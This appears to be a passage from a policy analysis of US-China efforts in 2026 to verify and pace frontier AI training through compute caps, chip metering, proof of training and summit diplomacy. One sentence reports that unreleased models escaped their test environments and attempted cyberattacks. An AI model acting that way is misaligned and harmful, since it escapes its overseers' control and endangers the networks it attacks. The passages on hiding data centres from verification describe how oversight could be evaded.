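| Size of hidden cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

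Satellite searches would protect fairly well against a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP but hardly at all against one of 10²⁴. To detect smaller runs, the MIRI draft also relies on informers, sales records, police work and short-notice inspections. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a state that actively conceals its data centre might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At the top of that range, enforcement of even a 10²⁷ FLOP ban would be uncertain. Lower caps are therefore safer on paper but harder to check, and the pressure to lower them grows each year as algorithms improve.

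### What is ready and what is missing

Ansari's 2026 study assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty needs most tend to be the least developed. Governments could already inspect data centres and monitor their power use. A worldwide chip registry and software that checks a chip's location would both need engineering work but no scientific breakthrough.

Metering on the chip is less advanced. The H100 already counts its operations to help engineers find faults, but its owner can reach the counters through the firmware and might falsify them. The researcher James Petrie has proposed adding some 10,000 security blocks to each chip, though nobody has yet built a working version. Each block would have an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would stop part of the chip if no new licence arrived. The blocks would take up at most 400 million of an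 H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

Proof of training would let a developer show what it trained without handing over the model. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and record the data used between copies. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Researchers have described such methods but have not shown that they are secure or fast enough for the largest training runs.

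Ansari draws on estimates that chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, in which case governments could no longer rely on a few companies to install the controls. Ansari's informed guess is that this opportunity will end between about 2032 and 2036.

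The controls do not have to be unbreakable. A well-equipped state could alter a few chips in a laboratory, but it would struggle to alter thousands without leaving traces. Ansari therefore recommends the IAEA's approach of using seals and cameras to reveal tampering. A secret design change at the factory is a greater worry, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

Scher and colleagues also suggest a simpler control. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could replace the cables with slow ones. This would be cheap and easy to check, but would become less effective as developers learn to train over slow connections.

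### How verification gives a state influence

Governments are reluctant to accept limits when they can't check whether the other side is complying. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A government that provides a working way to check compliance can therefore make new limits possible, and it has little reason to start with limits it dislikes.

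The United States has the best chance of doing this, because its companies design most AI chips. If Nvidia built a reliable meter and Washington offered it for use in a treaty, negotiators would find it easiest to write limits in the unit the meter counts, and Huawei would have to build a compatible meter for its own chips. American officials could also offer a meter that records training but little about military use, and so keep that subject out of the agreement.

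This influence would depend on trust. China would be unlikely to accept a sealed American device that might collect secrets or switch off its data centres. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown too, because it would give great power to the few states that produce them. Petrie and colleagues suggest open-source designs that anyone can examine, and licences that need approval from several governments. Both would make the device more acceptable by reducing the supplier's control.

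China can instead offer access, because only its government can let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. It could decide which checks are possible there and ask for something in return. A smaller state might gain a role by hosting the computer on which inspectors repeat parts of training runs. But no government has yet provided a system for these checks that rival states trust, so all of this influence is still potential.

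### The three meetings of 2026

The two governments had one narrow agreement to build on. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. The agreement placed no limit on AI training or chips.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, mainly to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran, but AI was also on the agenda. According to an opinion column in Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI" as the two risks that needed the leaders' attention. Neither side had officially announced a concrete agreement by the time Trump left, although *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (Atkinson, 2026) assesses many proposed deals. ORF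 Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* criticises the two powers for making money from nearly the best compute while leaving the rules on AI vague. By its account, neither leader was trying to limit compute.

Pressure for a broader deal grew over the summer. The employees published their letter in late July. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, after unreleased models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A poll in early October found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

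Expectations for the leaders' second meeting, in September, were mixed. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put fears of catastrophe at the top of the agenda. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to send a serious signal, because companies and other important groups might not consider slowing down until either government made it a priority.

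The result was closer to Campbell's prediction. After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could help if, for example, an American model broke into a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide whether it was an attack. It would not show how many chips either country has, but Scher and colleagues expect any treaty to begin with modest steps of this kind.

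The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments described the outcome differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

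"Joint" guardrails seem to require some common rule, whereas each country can promise human control on its own and decide what that means. Neither phrase includes a number or a way to check compliance. Published accounts of the three meetings do not mention a cap on training, a chip register or inspections. Officials may have discussed these in private, but so far there is no sign that either side has raised any of the researchers' drafts in the talks.

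### What a deal on pacing would limit

Much of the debate in late 2026 concerned "pacing" instead of a complete halt. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when developers in one country or worldwide produce AI above a certain level of ability. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing the speed of development, faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't cope. Leicht's main complaint is that no one knows what this would mean in practice. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) stresses that most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up.

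A limit on pace that sounds equal could keep China second. For example, if the agreement measured pace by compute, which is only one possible measure, and let each country increase its compute by the same percentage every year, the present American lead of about seven to one would last as long as the agreement did.

An equal cap on each training run would suit China better than a common growth rate. Both countries have more than enough chips for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, so America's larger supply would no longer let it train larger new models, though American companies could still run many more copies of existing ones. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Washington therefore has good reason to reject a common cap, as Beijing does to reject a common growth rate.

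The United States could try to get around this problem by slowing down first. Lifland and colleagues argue that this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less to steal. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, estimating that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The two groups disagree mainly about how much Chinese developers depend on American advances, and testing this with an actual pause would be very risky. Scher and colleagues add that even a joint pause would fail within perhaps a couple of years if other countries stayed outside it.

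### Trade pressure as a way to reach a deal

Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the view that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The deal therefore has to be mutual, and the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get it. The obvious targets are chips, chipmaking machines and rented compute.

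An example with invented numbers shows why even a fair deal might need a threat behind it. Suppose Beijing values equality with the United States at 100 and falling far behind at 10. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of catching up in an open race, the race is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, so it would refuse a mutual deal worth 60. If throttling cut its chance of catching up to 20%, the race would be worth only 28, and Beijing would prefer the deal. A supplier that threatens to withhold chips has the same kind of power as the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

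Fear of AI itself could have a similar effect. If Beijing also saw a 10% chance that the race would end in disaster and leave everyone with nothing, the value of racing would fall from 64 to 57.6, and Beijing would accept the deal worth 60 without a threat. Scher and colleagues hope for this change of mind. The choice between persuasion and pressure depends a good deal on whether Chinese leaders already take the danger seriously, which is hard to judge from their public promise of human control.

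Beijing may also distrust the precedents that the treaty drafts rely on. The Townhall columnist told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark doesn't establish Beijing's policy, but it shows how the weaker of two rivals can view an agreement between them.

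The United States already restricts most of what it could threaten to restrict, so it would have to find tighter controls or offer to relax the current ones. Such an offer is worth less while Beijing discourages purchases of American chips. China could also respond with its controls on rare earths. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation. That would also make a compute treaty harder to verify, because verification is easiest while a few companies make all the chips.

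The United States has not settled on a strategy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China over technology and firmly enforcing controls on chips and compute, but considers a middle course more likely. A middle course could leave American negotiators with little to trade, since China will not concede much to remove controls that it can partly evade. The defence bill before Congress in December would also limit what they could trade, because the president could not offer China Blackwell-class chips in a deal while the bill's ban on their sale was in force.
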